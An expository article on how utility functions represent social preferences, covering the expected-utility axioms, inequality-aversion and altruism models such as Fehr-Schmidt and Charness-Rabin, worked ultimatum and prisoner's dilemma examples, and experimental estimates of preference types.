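# Social and mixed preferences in utility-based models of agents

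## What a utility function is and what it leaves open

Social preferences are preferences that depend on what happens to other people as well as to oneself. A person who has them may give money to a stranger, reject a profitable offer that she finds insulting, or pay to stop a rival from getting ahead. Economists, game theorists and philosophers usually describe an agent (any person or thing that chooses between options) by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent ranks higher. In the simplest models, the number is the agent's own money. Laboratory experiments since the early 1980s have made those models hard to defend, and theorists have proposed functions that also include other people's money, their happiness, or feelings such as guilt and anger. Some agents are even harder to describe because their values conflict. For example, a manager may care about both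 her staff and her promises to shareholders without having settled how much of one she would give up for the other.

How much of an agent's social and mixed preferences a utility function can represent depends on what a utility function is. In the standard account, it is more modest than the word "utility" suggests.

### From a ranking to numbers

The account starts from preference, a comparison between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preferring one option to another as judging it more desirable or more worthy of choice. If an agent can compare every pair in a finite list of options, and her comparisons never run in a circle, then each option can be given a number so that the options she prefers get higher numbers. Only the order of the numbers carries information, so three holidays could be numbered 1, 2 and 3 or equally well 1, 50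 and 1,000.

Numbers that only rank outcomes cannot be used to compare gambles. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble seems better. But the top outcome could be numbered 10 instead of 5 without changing the ranking, and the averages would then be 3 and 5, which favors the second gamble.

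We can solve this by using the agent's attitude to gambles to set the spacing between options. In the encyclopedia's example, somebody prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To place Bangkok on the scale, we consider a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If she becomes indifferent at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. This equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

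This method takes for granted that she values a lottery at its expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what would justify the assumption. They wrote down four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, she ranks C at least as high as A.
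- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some mixture of A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same odds, leaves her ranking of them unchanged.

They proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that she always ranks lotteries by the expected value of u. The function describes a pattern in her preferences, so she need not calculate anything or have heard of utility.

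The theorem leaves the zero point and the unit free, as with temperature scales. If u represents the agent, so does k × u + c for any positive k and any c, and no other function does. With k = 4 and c = 1, the utilities of the three holidays change from 0, 3/4 and 1 to 1, 4 and 5. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales, so that comparison is meaningful. Cardiff is worth five times as much as Amsterdam only on the second scale; on the first, the ratio is undefined because Amsterdam's utility is 0. The numbers alone also can't be used to compare two people. Two travellers may share every preference, including those over lotteries, while one loves the idea of Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

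Each axiom has critics. Completeness requires a person to be able to rank any two options, but it is doubtful that a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. If preference just means choice, completeness holds automatically, because a person who has to choose will choose something. But if preference is a judgment, she may not have made one. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10, though the same people will risk crossing a street to pick up a $10 note.

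Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Somebody draws one of a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Now change the prize on those 66 tickets to nothing in both options. The choice is then between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many people go for the larger prize. Independence rules out this pair of choices, because the 66 tickets pay the same whichever option one takes. (A wish to give two people a fair chance at a prize puts the same axiom under a different strain.)

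### Self-interest is not among the axioms

The four conditions don't restrict whose outcomes the agent ranks. A person can satisfy them all while ranking everything by her sister's income, or by how badly her neighbour does. In this theory, "rational" means consistent. Gintis (2005) thought this should be obvious to economists, but spelled it out in *Behavioral Game Theory and Contemporary Economic Theory* because so many of them called generous behaviour irrational.

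Gintis also cites an experiment by the economists James Andreoni and John Miller, who gave each subject a sum to divide with another person. They varied both the sum and the price of giving (how much the subject gave up for each dollar the other received). Gintis reports that 75% of the subjects gave something away, and 98% passed a standard test of consistency that economists apply to shoppers facing different prices and budgets. So people do trade their own money against other people's in an orderly way. The experiment involved no lotteries, though, so it supports the existence of a ranking but doesn't test independence.

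Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, describe the rationality assumption as "stated broadly and implemented narrowly" by economists. The broad version is that agents have goals and pursue them as well as their circumstances allow. The narrow version adds that these goals concern only the agent's own material well-being. Game theory needs only the broad version, so it can admit other motives without any change to its mathematics.

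Because the theorem doesn't limit how finely a theorist may describe outcomes, she can make almost any odd choice consistent with utility maximisation by adding a detail, such as changing "$10" to "$10 accepted from a man who insulted me". Saying that a person maximises some utility function therefore tells us little about her. A model of social preferences makes predictions only when the theorist specifies a particular function, including what it depends on, and keeps it fixed across situations.

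### Payoffs and games

In experiments on social preferences, a payoff is the material result of a game for a player, usually money. Utility is the number that represents how the player ranks the whole outcome. Game theorists often use "payoff" for both, which has caused a good deal of confusion. The outcome need not be material. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists being the winner and feeling guilty alongside money as possible consequences, and adds that only the players' evaluation of the consequence matters to the theory.

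*Testing game theory* (Weibull, 2000) distinguishes between a game form, a game protocol, and a game. A game form specifies who moves when, what each player knows at that point, and which actions are open to her. A game protocol adds the material consequences of each course of play, and a game also includes the players' preferences. An experimenter chooses the protocol, but the subjects bring their own preferences, so the experimenter does not know in advance which game they are playing.

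His example is a simplified ultimatum game. A proposer offers either an equal split of some money or a 90/10 split in his own favour. The equal split takes effect at once, but the responder may reject the 90/10 split, in which case both get nothing. The game has three possible outcomes. If each player ranks them without ties, each has six possible rankings, so the same protocol can produce 36 different games. Early experimenters assumed that both players cared only about their own money, in which case the proposer should offer 10% and the responder should accept. In experiments, proposers often offered much more and responders often rejected small shares, and some researchers concluded that game theory had failed.

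Weibull objects that the experimenters had tested five hypotheses together: that the responder prefers 10% to nothing, that she acts on her preferences, that the proposer knows both of these things, that he prefers 90% to half, and that he acts on his own preferences and knowledge. Suppose instead that the responder would rather see both get nothing than accept 10%. A proposer who knows this, and who cares only about his own money, offers the equal split, so the standard theory predicts the behaviour that was supposed to refute it. Weibull also points out that two courses of play that end with the same money can differ in ways that matter to a player. For example, a person may refuse money she knows is stolen. His objection protects game theory from a hasty refutation, but it also leaves the theory without a prediction until somebody finds out what the players want, which he complains that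 experimenters seldom try to do.

### The prisoner's dilemma with some altruism

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much turns on the difference. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, and receive these payoffs in money (the row player's first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cares only about her own money defects whatever the other player does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two such players therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

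Now let each player's utility be her own payoff plus *a* times the other's, where *a* measures how much she cares about the other's payoff. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives her a utility of 3 + 3*a* and defecting 5, so cooperating is better when *a* exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating gives her 5*a* and defecting 1 + *a*, so cooperating is better when *a* exceeds 1/4.

| Weight on the other's payoff | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
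|---|---|---|
| *a* below 1/4 | defect | defect |
| *a* between 1/4 and 2/3 | defect | cooperate |
| *a* above 2/3 | cooperate | cooperate |

Only the top row is a prisoner's dilemma in utility. In the bottom row, cooperating is best whatever the other player does, even though the experimenter's money payoffs are the same in both rows.

In the middle row, where *a* = 1/2, the player does best to cooperate with someone who defects and to defect on someone who cooperates. Cooperating raises a defector's payoff by 4 and lowers her own by 1, while it raises a cooperator's payoff by 3 and lowers her own by 2. If she is unsure what the other player will do, and the formula also gives her utilities for gambles, she should cooperate only when she puts the chance of his cooperating below 2/3. But most people would expect a decent person to be kinder to those who cooperate. A fixed weight cannot produce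 that pattern here, so Segal and Sobel let the weight rise when the other player acts more kindly.

The thresholds depend on the payoffs. *Social preferences*, from the textbook CORE Econ, analyzes a dilemma between two farmers, Anil and Bala, who each choose between a toxic pesticide and a harmless method of pest control. The payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the example, Anil is altruistic enough to choose the harmless method whatever Bala does. Under the formula above, both thresholds in that game are exactly 1/2, so the odd middle range disappears.

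Altruism does not remove dilemmas in general, either. *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* points out that for several kinds of altruist, some situations are prisoner's dilemmas for players of that kind. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 6 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gains 20 and the lone cooperator loses 10. For two players with *a* = 1/2, the utilities are 15 for the lone defector, 9 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 0 for the lone cooperator. Dividing by three, which the theorem permits, gives 5, 3, 1 and 0 again, this time in utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* has an older illustration, in which soldiers wait for an attack. Each may be brave and want the whole line to stand, yet prefer running to a death that changes nothing, and so the army flees.

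### Three jobs for one word

In *Utility*, Broome (1991) traces the word from its plain sense of usefulness to Jeremy Bentham, who used it to mean a thing's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. Economists later redefined it as a representation of preferences. The word now has all three meanings, and an argument that is sound for one can fail for another.

One job of a utility function is to summarise choice. The game theorist Ken Binmore takes this idea furthest. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, describes his view as follows. A player's utility for defecting is higher because she would choose to defect, so anyone who cooperates was by definition never in a prisoner's dilemma. Lehtinen agrees that a player whose utilities really are those of the dilemma should defect, but his reason is dominance, meaning that defecting is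 better for her whatever the other player does. He argues that choices in the game cannot define the utilities because the players never get to choose among all the outcomes. For example, neither player can choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, makes a similar point. In the dilemma's payoffs, each player prefers that the other cooperate, and her own behaviour in the game could not establish that preference. For him, preferences are "total subjective comparative evaluations", states of mind that explain choices together with beliefs. This seems right, and it matters particularly for social preferences because so many of them concern what other people do.

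The theorem doesn't justify using a utility function to measure welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who noted in 1951 that one could replace the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale with its square and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of the new number. Arrow wrote that the original scale is convenient for stating laws of choice under risk, but "it has nothing to do with welfare considerations". Treating it as a measure of welfare assumes that risk to a person's welfare is neither good nor bad for her, so that a guaranteed hour of something worthwhile is worth exactly as much as an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds that implausible on its face, though he grants that there is a better defence than the one economists usually gave.

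The economist John Harsanyi was on the other side of that dispute, but even he did not think that a person's actual choices measure her welfare. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he imagines a man with pneumonia who asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than A. The man's actual preference for B predicts what he will ask for, but A serves his interests, and he would prefer it if he knew the facts. Harsanyi wants welfare economics to use these informed preferences.

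People also use "utility" to name a motive, as when they say that somebody helps others "for the utility she gets out of it". Binmore and Lehtinen agree that this is a mistake, because utility represents a preference and is not a reason for having it. Harsanyi argues that if utility means happiness, and everyone acts for the sake of her own utility, then parents who make sacrifices for their children are really seeking their own happiness, which he calls absurd. If utility merely represents preferences, the parents can want their children's happiness for its own sake and still have a utility function.

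A player with *a* = 0.8 who cooperates with a defector in the first dilemma receives no money but has a utility of 4. If she had defected, she would have received 1 in money and had a utility of 1.8. The 4 is acceptable as a summary of her ranking, but it does not imply that the sacrifice makes her life better or that she made it in order to feel good.

Most of the theorists who disagree about social preferences could accept everything von Neumann and Morgenstern proved. They disagree about whether the utility function may include only payoffs or also other people's happiness, intentions and expectations. They also disagree about whether one number is enough for an agent who cannot trade her values against each other, or who will not give up any of one value for any amount of the others. They disagree most deeply about whether every motive is a preference. Amartya Sen objected to using a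 single ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare and choices together, and held that people sometimes act on a commitment that is not based on their own welfare or goals. Binmore answers that the theorist should include such commitments in the utilities before beginning the analysis.

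## Adding other people's payoffs to one utility function

The simplest way to model a person who cares about others is to keep a single utility function and include other people's payoffs in it alongside her own. Economists call such models distributional because they assume that only who ends up with how much matters to her. The models are appealing because one or two extra parameters per person can explain several kinds of behaviour that seem to contradict each other.

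Fehr and Charness (2024), a review published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2025, describes how people's choices in different games seem to contradict each other. In a dictator game, one player divides some money with a stranger who has no say. Fehr and Charness report that dictators give away about 20% on average, so they seem to want the other person to have money. In the ultimatum game, the stranger, called the responder, can refuse the offer and leave both players with nothing. Responders often refuse small offers, so they seem to want the other person not to have money. But when several responders compete for the same offer, they accept very little, as if they cared only about themselves.

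### One fixed weight

The prisoner's dilemma example used the simplest function of this kind. If *x* is a player's own payoff and *y* is the other player's, her utility is

u = x + a·y

With more than two players, *y* becomes the sum of everyone else's payoffs. A player with a positive *a* is an altruist, and one with a negative *a* is spiteful, meaning she will give up money to make others poorer.

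Spite can explain refusals in the ultimatum game. Suppose a responder puts a weight of *a* = −1/2 on the proposer's payoff and is offered *s* out of 10. Accepting gives her a utility of s − (10 − s)/2 and refusing gives her 0, so she refuses anything below 3.33. But with the same weight, she would give a stranger nothing in a dictator game. A fixed weight therefore cannot explain both spiteful refusals and giving, because giving requires a positive weight.

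The economist David Levine found in 1998 that the numbers also don't fit the explanation that the givers and the refusers are different people. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) retraces his argument. The rate at which responders refuse offers shows how much spite there is in the population. Proposers come from the same population, and when facing people that spiteful, they should offer considerably more than they do.

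Levine's own proposal was to let the weight depend on the other person's character. If the other player's altruism is *b*, the first player's utility is

u = x + [(a + k·b)/(1 + k)]·y

where *k*, between 0 and 1, measures how much she responds to what the other is like. Take a mildly kind player with *a* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.5. Facing an altruist with *b* = 0.8, she puts a weight of 0.4 on his payoff. Facing a spiteful man with *b* = −0.8, her weight is −0.13, and she will pay a little to hurt him. Levine found that this function fits ultimatum games and several other experiments quite well. However, she usually has to guess *b* from what the other player does, so her utility now depends on her beliefs as well as on payoffs, a step that models of reciprocity take further.

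### Being behind and being ahead

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), kept to payoffs and let the weight depend on who has more. For two players, their function is

u = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The first "max" term is the amount by which she is behind, or zero if she isn't, and the second is the amount by which she is ahead. α (alpha) measures how much she dislikes having less than the other player, and β (beta) measures how much she dislikes having more. With more than two players, she compares herself with each of the others, and the formula uses the average gap on each side. Economists often call α envy and β guilt. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) points out that the second label is misleading, because a person can dislike being ahead without believing she has wronged anyone.

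Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β lies between 0 and 1 and that α is at least as large as β. If β were above 1, a person who is ahead would throw away her own money to narrow the gap.

The same function produces both the gift and the refusal because the weight on the other person's money changes sign depending on who is ahead. When she is behind, the terms collect to (1 + α)x − αy, so she values the other's money negatively. When she is ahead, they collect to (1 − β)x + βy, so she values it positively. A person with α = 1 and β = 0.6 would pay up to 50 cents to take a dollar away from somebody richer, and would also give a dollar of her own to somebody poorer.

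In the dictator game, the formula implies that a person with β above 1/2 shares equally and a person with β below 1/2 keeps everything. Actual gifts cluster at nothing and at half, but many people give something in between, which the formula doesn't predict because it is linear.

### The ultimatum game, worked through

A responder receives an offer of *s* out of 10, with *s* below 5. If she accepts, she has *s* and the proposer has 10 − s, so she is behind by 10 − 2s and her utility is s − α(10 − 2s). If she refuses, both have nothing, there is no gap, and her utility is 0. She refuses when

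s < 10α/(1 + 2α)

With α = 1, the threshold is 3.33. It rises with α but never reaches 5, so nobody with this function refuses an equal split.

Fehr and Schmidt also guessed how α varies in the population, choosing the share of people with each value to match earlier ultimatum experiments. The first two columns below show this distribution, as listed in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022). The other columns follow from the formula, assuming that an indifferent responder accepts.

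| α | Share of responders | Refuses offers below | Responders who accept an offer at that level | Proposer's average earnings from that offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.50 | 60% | 4.50 |
| 1 | 30% | 3.33 | 90% | 6.00 |
| 4 | 10% | 4.44 | 100% | 5.56 |

A proposer who cares only about money, and who knows these shares but not which type of responder he faces, does best by offering a third. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30% and 0.6 for the rest. Proposers with a β of 0.6 offer half. Those with a β of 0.25 do slightly better offering 4.44 than 3.33, and the average offer is 4.33. In experiments, responders get about 40% of the money. Fehr and Schmidt picked the numbers to fit games like this one, so the match is not evidence for the model. A better test is whether the same function also fits games where people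 behave quite differently.

### Why the same person accepts almost nothing from a market

Now suppose two responders face one proposer, who offers 0.3 out of 10. If only one responder accepts, she gets the 0.3. If both accept, a coin toss decides who gets it. If both refuse, all three players get nothing. A responder with α = 1 and β = 0.6 would refuse this offer if she were alone with the proposer, because accepting would give her a utility of 0.3 − 9.4 = −9.1.

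Suppose she expects the other responder to accept. If she refuses, she gets 0, the proposer gets 9.7 and the other responder gets 0.3. She is behind them by 5 on average, so her utility is −5. If she accepts and wins the toss, she gets 0.3, which is 9.4 less than the proposer and 0.3 more than the other responder. Averaging over the two comparisons, her utility is 0.3 − 4.7 − 0.09, or −4.49. If she accepts and loses the toss, her utility is −5, the same as if she had refused. Accepting is therefore better, although her utility is negative either way. The proposer gets 9.7 whatever she does, and refusing only ensures that she is behind the other responder too.

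Winning the toss gives her 0.3 + 0.3α − 0.15β more utility than losing it. This difference is positive for any α and β in Fehr and Schmidt's range and grows with α, so the more she dislikes being behind, the more eagerly she accepts.

But if she were sure that the other responder would refuse, accepting would give her a utility of −4.49 and refusing would give her 0, so she would refuse too. Two responders who both hate inequality could therefore hold out together if each trusted the other to refuse. A single selfish responder would prevent this, because he accepts any positive offer. Fehr and Charness cite experiments by Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2009) in which competing responders' beliefs about each other largely determined what they did.

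This is the best argument for adding other people's payoffs to the utility function and nothing else. Before 1999, hard bargaining in markets looked like evidence that social preferences were weak or disappeared under pressure. The calculation shows that people can have strong social preferences but no way to act on them. How fairly people behave depends on how fair-minded they are, what the rules are, and who else is playing.

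### Shares, totals and the worst-off

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a similar model in 2000. In their function, utility depends on a player's own payoff and on her share of the total:

u = f(x, x/total)

She prefers more money for a given share, and for a given amount of money she is happiest when her share is 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of players. With two players this works much like Fehr and Schmidt's model, except that the function can be curved, so it allows for gifts between nothing and half. With three or more players, the models also differ because Bolton and Ockenfels' player doesn't care how the others divide what she leaves them.

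*Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) includes a choice that happens to test Bolton and Ockenfels' function. It asked 24 people to choose between 575 for each of three players and a division that gave the chooser 600 and the other two 900 and 300. The chooser's share is exactly a third in both, and the second division pays her more, so the function implies that everyone would choose it, but only 46% did.

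Charness and Rabin's own model has no aversion to inequality as such. Their players care about their own payoff, about the total, and about whoever has least:

u = (1 − λ)·x + λ·[δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × sum of all payoffs]

Here λ is how much the player cares about others, and δ sets how that concern is split between the worst-off person's payoff and the total payoff. She always prefers that another person have more if nobody ends up with less, but she cares most about the person who has the least.

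With two players, most of these models are versions of the formula u = (1 − w)·x + w·y, where x is the player's own payoff, y is the other player's payoff, and *w* is the weight she gives to y. This weight can differ depending on whether she is behind or ahead.

| Model | Weight when behind | Weight when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 0 |
| Linear altruism or spite | a/(1 + a) | a/(1 + a) |
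| Fehr and Schmidt | −α | β |
| Charness and Rabin | λ(1 − δ)/(1 + λ(1 − δ)) | λ/(1 + λ(1 − δ)) |
| Only the lowest payoff matters | 0 | 1 |

If λ and δ are both 1/2, for example, Charness and Rabin's player puts a weight of 0.2 on the other player's payoff when she is behind and 0.4 when she is ahead. The weight of 0.2 corresponds to an α of −0.2 in Fehr and Schmidt's model. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about whether the weight is positive or negative when a player is behind.

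### Whether giving is consistent

The economists James Andreoni and John Miller, whose experiment on the price of giving came up earlier, used a curved function that economists had long applied to consumers and firms, known as CES (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

u = [m·xʳ + (1 − m)·yʳ]^(1/r)

*m* is the weight on her own payoff, and *r*, which is at most 1, determines how far a gain to one person can make up for a loss to the other. Suppose *m* is 1/2 and the division is 8 and 2. At *r* = 1 only the sum matters, so the division is as good to her as 5 each. At *r* = −1 it is as good as 3.2 each. As *r* falls without limit, the value approaches 2 each, because in the limit only the lower payoff counts. Economists call that extreme Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible.

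The consistency test that nearly all their subjects passed shows whether any such function exists. Suppose someone has $10 to divide with another person, and each dollar she gives up reaches him as $1. She keeps $8 and gives $2, although she could have kept $9 and given $1. Later she has $9.50, and each dollar she gives up reaches him as $2. If she now keeps $9 and he gets $1, she contradicts her earlier choice, because she could have kept $8 and given him $2 again with 50 cents left over. Choices that never conflict in this way, directly or through a chain of comparisons, fit some utility function over the two payoffs.

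The functions differed considerably from person to person. Capraro and colleagues reported that 22.7% of the dictators were perfectly selfish, 14.2% equalised the payoffs, and 6.2% gave only when the other person gained more than the dictator gave up, which maximises the total payoff. The other 57% fell into milder versions of these types. The near-Rawlsian group had an *r* of −0.35, while the mild utilitarians had 0.67.

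But in that experiment, people could raise the other person's payoff only at a cost to themselves, and they could not pay to lower it. CES utility always rises with the other's payoff, so it cannot represent envy. A consistent giver in these tests might still refuse an unfair offer, which CES utility could not explain.

### Equality or a larger total

Charness and Rabin thought that the evidence for inequality aversion had a serious flaw. In an ultimatum game, a responder can destroy money only by making the payoffs more equal, and she gets the chance only after somebody has treated her badly. Her refusal could be a dislike of inequality or it could be retaliation. They designed 29 short games to separate the two, and 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, most of them students, made 1,697 decisions for real money. In three of the games, one player simply chose between two outcomes (her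 own payoff comes first here):

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Choosers | Chose option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 400, 750 | 26 | 69% |
| 400, 400 | 375, 750 | 48 in Barcelona, 32 in Berkeley | 48% and 50% |
| 0, 0 | 200, 800 | 36 | 100% |

In the first game, equality costs the chooser nothing, so anyone with a positive α should take option 1, but only 31% did. The second game fits Fehr and Schmidt's model even less well, because about half of the choosers paid 25 to put themselves further behind. They gave up 1 for every 14 that the other person gained, which requires an α below −0.067.

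The third game offers the same money as an 80/20 split in an ultimatum game, but nobody has made an unfair offer. A person with an α above 1/3 should choose nothing for both players. Fehr and Schmidt guess that 70% of people have such an α, yet none of the 36 subjects made that choice. Taken alone, this would suggest that refusals in the ultimatum game have nothing to do with payoffs, but Charness and Rabin caution that their subjects may have been less destructive than most. Only 9% to 12% of them destroyed the money even when the first player had turned down an equal split to bring about this choice.

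Charness and Rabin also compared the models across all the two-person games in which one player decided alone. A model that permits both options can't be wrong about a choice, so the useful test is the choices where it permits only one. Their model, in which people care about the total payoff and the worst-off player's payoff, predicted 87% of those correctly. Self-interest predicted 64% and inequality aversion 46%, which is less than random guessing would get on average. The gap somewhat overstates the case for their model, because reducing inequality generally cost more in these games than raising the total did.

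When they estimated a single pair of weights from all second movers' choices, β was about 0.42 and α was about 0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A model in which people care about those who have less and ignore those who have more did as well as either theory. In 2022 lecture slides that he calls somewhat dated, Rabin concludes that about 30% of people dislike a richer person's gains, about 70% like them, and few feel strongly either way. In the most destructive unprovoked choice he knew of, 23% paid 25 to cut the other person's payoff from 750 to 375.

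The economists Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel took the dispute to three-person groups in 2004. About 380 economics and business students chose between divisions that always gave the chooser the same amount, which removed self-interest. An invented example shows how such a choice can separate the motives:

| Division | Chooser | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 18 | 2 | 28 |
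| B | 8 | 12 | 5 | 25 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

Someone who wants the largest total picks A, and someone who wants to help the worst-off person picks B. Someone who fits Fehr and Schmidt's model picks C, because nobody there has more than she does and the person below her is not much worse off than in B. In an earlier draft of their review, Fehr and Charness report that Engelmann and Strobel's students cared about both the total and the worst-off person, and that inequality itself had no significant role. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicted better than Bolton and Ockenfels', but Capraro and colleagues say this is only because it often favours the same division as a concern for the worst-off does.

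In 2006 Fehr, Michael Naef and Schmidt replied that Engelmann and Strobel's participants were an unusual group. Most economics and business students preferred the larger total to equality, while students of other subjects and junior bank employees tended to prefer equality. This is a strong reply, since economics students spend years learning to see forgone surplus as waste, and Charness and Rabin's participants in Barcelona were also mostly economics and business students.

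Many people care about both the total and how the worse-off person fares. *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality* (2026) describes an experiment in which 246 parents allocated tokens between two children. On the CES scale, 12.6% of the parents considered only the worse-off child, 10.6% maximised the sum, and the remaining roughly three quarters were in between.

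Both camps also assume that equal payoffs are fair, which is reasonable when nobody has earned the money. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues (2007) had people earn it first. Each participant chose how much to invest, and chance set the rate of return at 4 or 2. Suppose one invests 100 at the high rate and her partner invests 50 at the low rate. Together they produce 500. A strict egalitarian gives her 250. Someone who rewards her investment but not her luck gives her two thirds, or 333, and a libertarian gives her the 400 she produced. Cappelen and colleagues' utility function subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between what a person keeps and what she thinks is fair. Fehr and Charness, and Capraro and colleagues, quote slightly different estimates from this study, but in both, roughly four in ten participants were strict egalitarians, four in ten rewarded only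 investment, and fewer than one in five were libertarians. A dictator who keeps most of the money may therefore be acting on her idea of fairness. One utility function can still represent her, but its inputs have to include how the money was produced.

### How many people are of each type

The economist Rudolf Kerschbamer devised a test that allows for envy as well as kindness. Subjects make a series of choices between an equal split and an unequal one. In some the unequal split puts them behind, in others ahead, and the cost of choosing it varies. Their choices reveal the signs of α and β. Altruists never dislike the other's gains and like them in at least one of the two positions (α ≤ 0 and β ≥ 0, not both zero). In inequality-averse people both numbers are positive. Spiteful people never like the other's gains and dislike them in at least one position. Fehr and Charness collect the results:

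| Sample | People | Altruistic | Inequality-averse | Spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Austria | 92 | 34% | 12% | 3% | 49% |
| Students, Austria | 132 | 28% | 8% | 5% | 58% |
| Students, Austria | 195 | 50% | 7% | 7% | 34% |
| Students, Germany | 280 | 29% | 9% | 2% | 58% |
| Students, Poland | 101 | 49% | 12% | 10% | 29% |
| General, Denmark | 885 | 47% | 23% | 9% | 20% |
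| General, United States | 1,000 | 28% | 42% | 8% | 17% |
| General, Germany, 2016 | 2,794 | 13% | 65% | 14% | 5% |
| General, Germany, 2018 | 2,583 | 12% | 68% | 11% | 8% |

This does much to settle the dispute over equality. Inequality-averse people are rare among students, who supplied most of the evidence against inequality aversion, but much more common in the general population. Selfish people are much more common among students than in the general population. Studies that used a computer to sort people into groups, without fixing the types in advance, support this. In one Danish and two Swiss samples of the general population, the largest group was inequality-averse (37% to 51%), followed by altruists (30% to 34%) and mostly selfish people (15% to 33%).

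Fehr and Charness also conclude that altruism is more common among students, at 37% on average compared with 19% in the general population. This conclusion seems less secure, because they calculated the 19% by weighting the samples by size and counted the German panel twice. Danes were as altruistic as almost any of the student groups, and the difference between Denmark and Germany is larger than most of the differences between students and everybody else. The test also sorts people by the sign of their preferences, so a person who would give up a cent for equality counts the same as one who would give up half her money.

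### How large the weights are

Nunnari and Pozzi collected every estimate of α and β they could find. Their first version, from July 2022, covered 85 estimates from 26 articles, and the December version covered 289 from 40. In the December version, the average α was 0.467 and the average β was 0.331. There was a 95% probability that the true value lay between 0.302 and 0.642 for α, and between 0.266 and 0.396 for β. Fehr and Charness cite a later update with 297 estimates from 41 articles, which puts α at 0.533 and β at 0.326. At that α, a responder refuses offers below about 2.6 out of 10.

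Nunnari and Pozzi found some signs that researchers report significant results more readily than non-significant ones, but correcting for this left both averages clearly positive, at 0.34 for α and 0.40 for β. The evidence gave less support to two of Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions. In 83 of 140 pairs of estimates, α was no larger than β. α and β were also almost unrelated, so how much people mind being behind tells us next to nothing about how much they mind being ahead.

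A bigger problem is that the average α depends on the type of experiment. In the updated figures, it is 0.727 in games where the other player also makes decisions, but only 0.266 in dictator experiments, where the other player cannot act. These values would put the refusal threshold at 3.0 and 1.7 out of 10, respectively. A few large estimates raise even the lower average considerably; in the December data, the median α from individual choices was −0.07. The average β differs in the opposite direction, at 0.214 in games and 0.387 in dictator experiments.

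If α measured a dislike of having less, it should not matter whether the other player had a say in the outcome. The comparison is mostly between studies with different subjects, which may explain some of the gap. But Nunnari and Pozzi's explanation is more convincing. In a game, the other player may have been greedy or unkind, and a model with no separate term for the responder's anger counts it as a dislike of being behind. *Inferring Hidden Motives* makes the same point about altruism. When a model leaves out a motive, the estimates of its other parameters include that motive's effects, so two studies that both report "altruism" may be measuring different things. An α estimated from ultimatum games is a reasonable guide to other ultimatum games, but it will overstate how many people would pay to make a richer neighbour poorer when he has done nothing to them.

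## Caring about how others fare by their own lights

The functions in the previous section all take payoffs as inputs, but people who care about each other often care about something other than payoffs. Suppose Ben receives $100 and gives $40 of it to his daughter because he would rather she had it. If his sister Ann cares about his payoff, she regrets the gift, which leaves him with $60. If she cares about his utility, she is pleased, because he did what he most wanted with the money. Economists call the first attitude paternalistic and the second nonpaternalistic. A paternalistic altruist wants other people to have what she considers good for them, such as money or health, while a nonpaternalistic one wants them to have what they themselves prefer, whatever that is.

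If Ben also cares about Ann's utility, then hers depends on his, which depends on hers, and so on. Economists call such utilities interdependent, and it isn't obvious that they have definite values.

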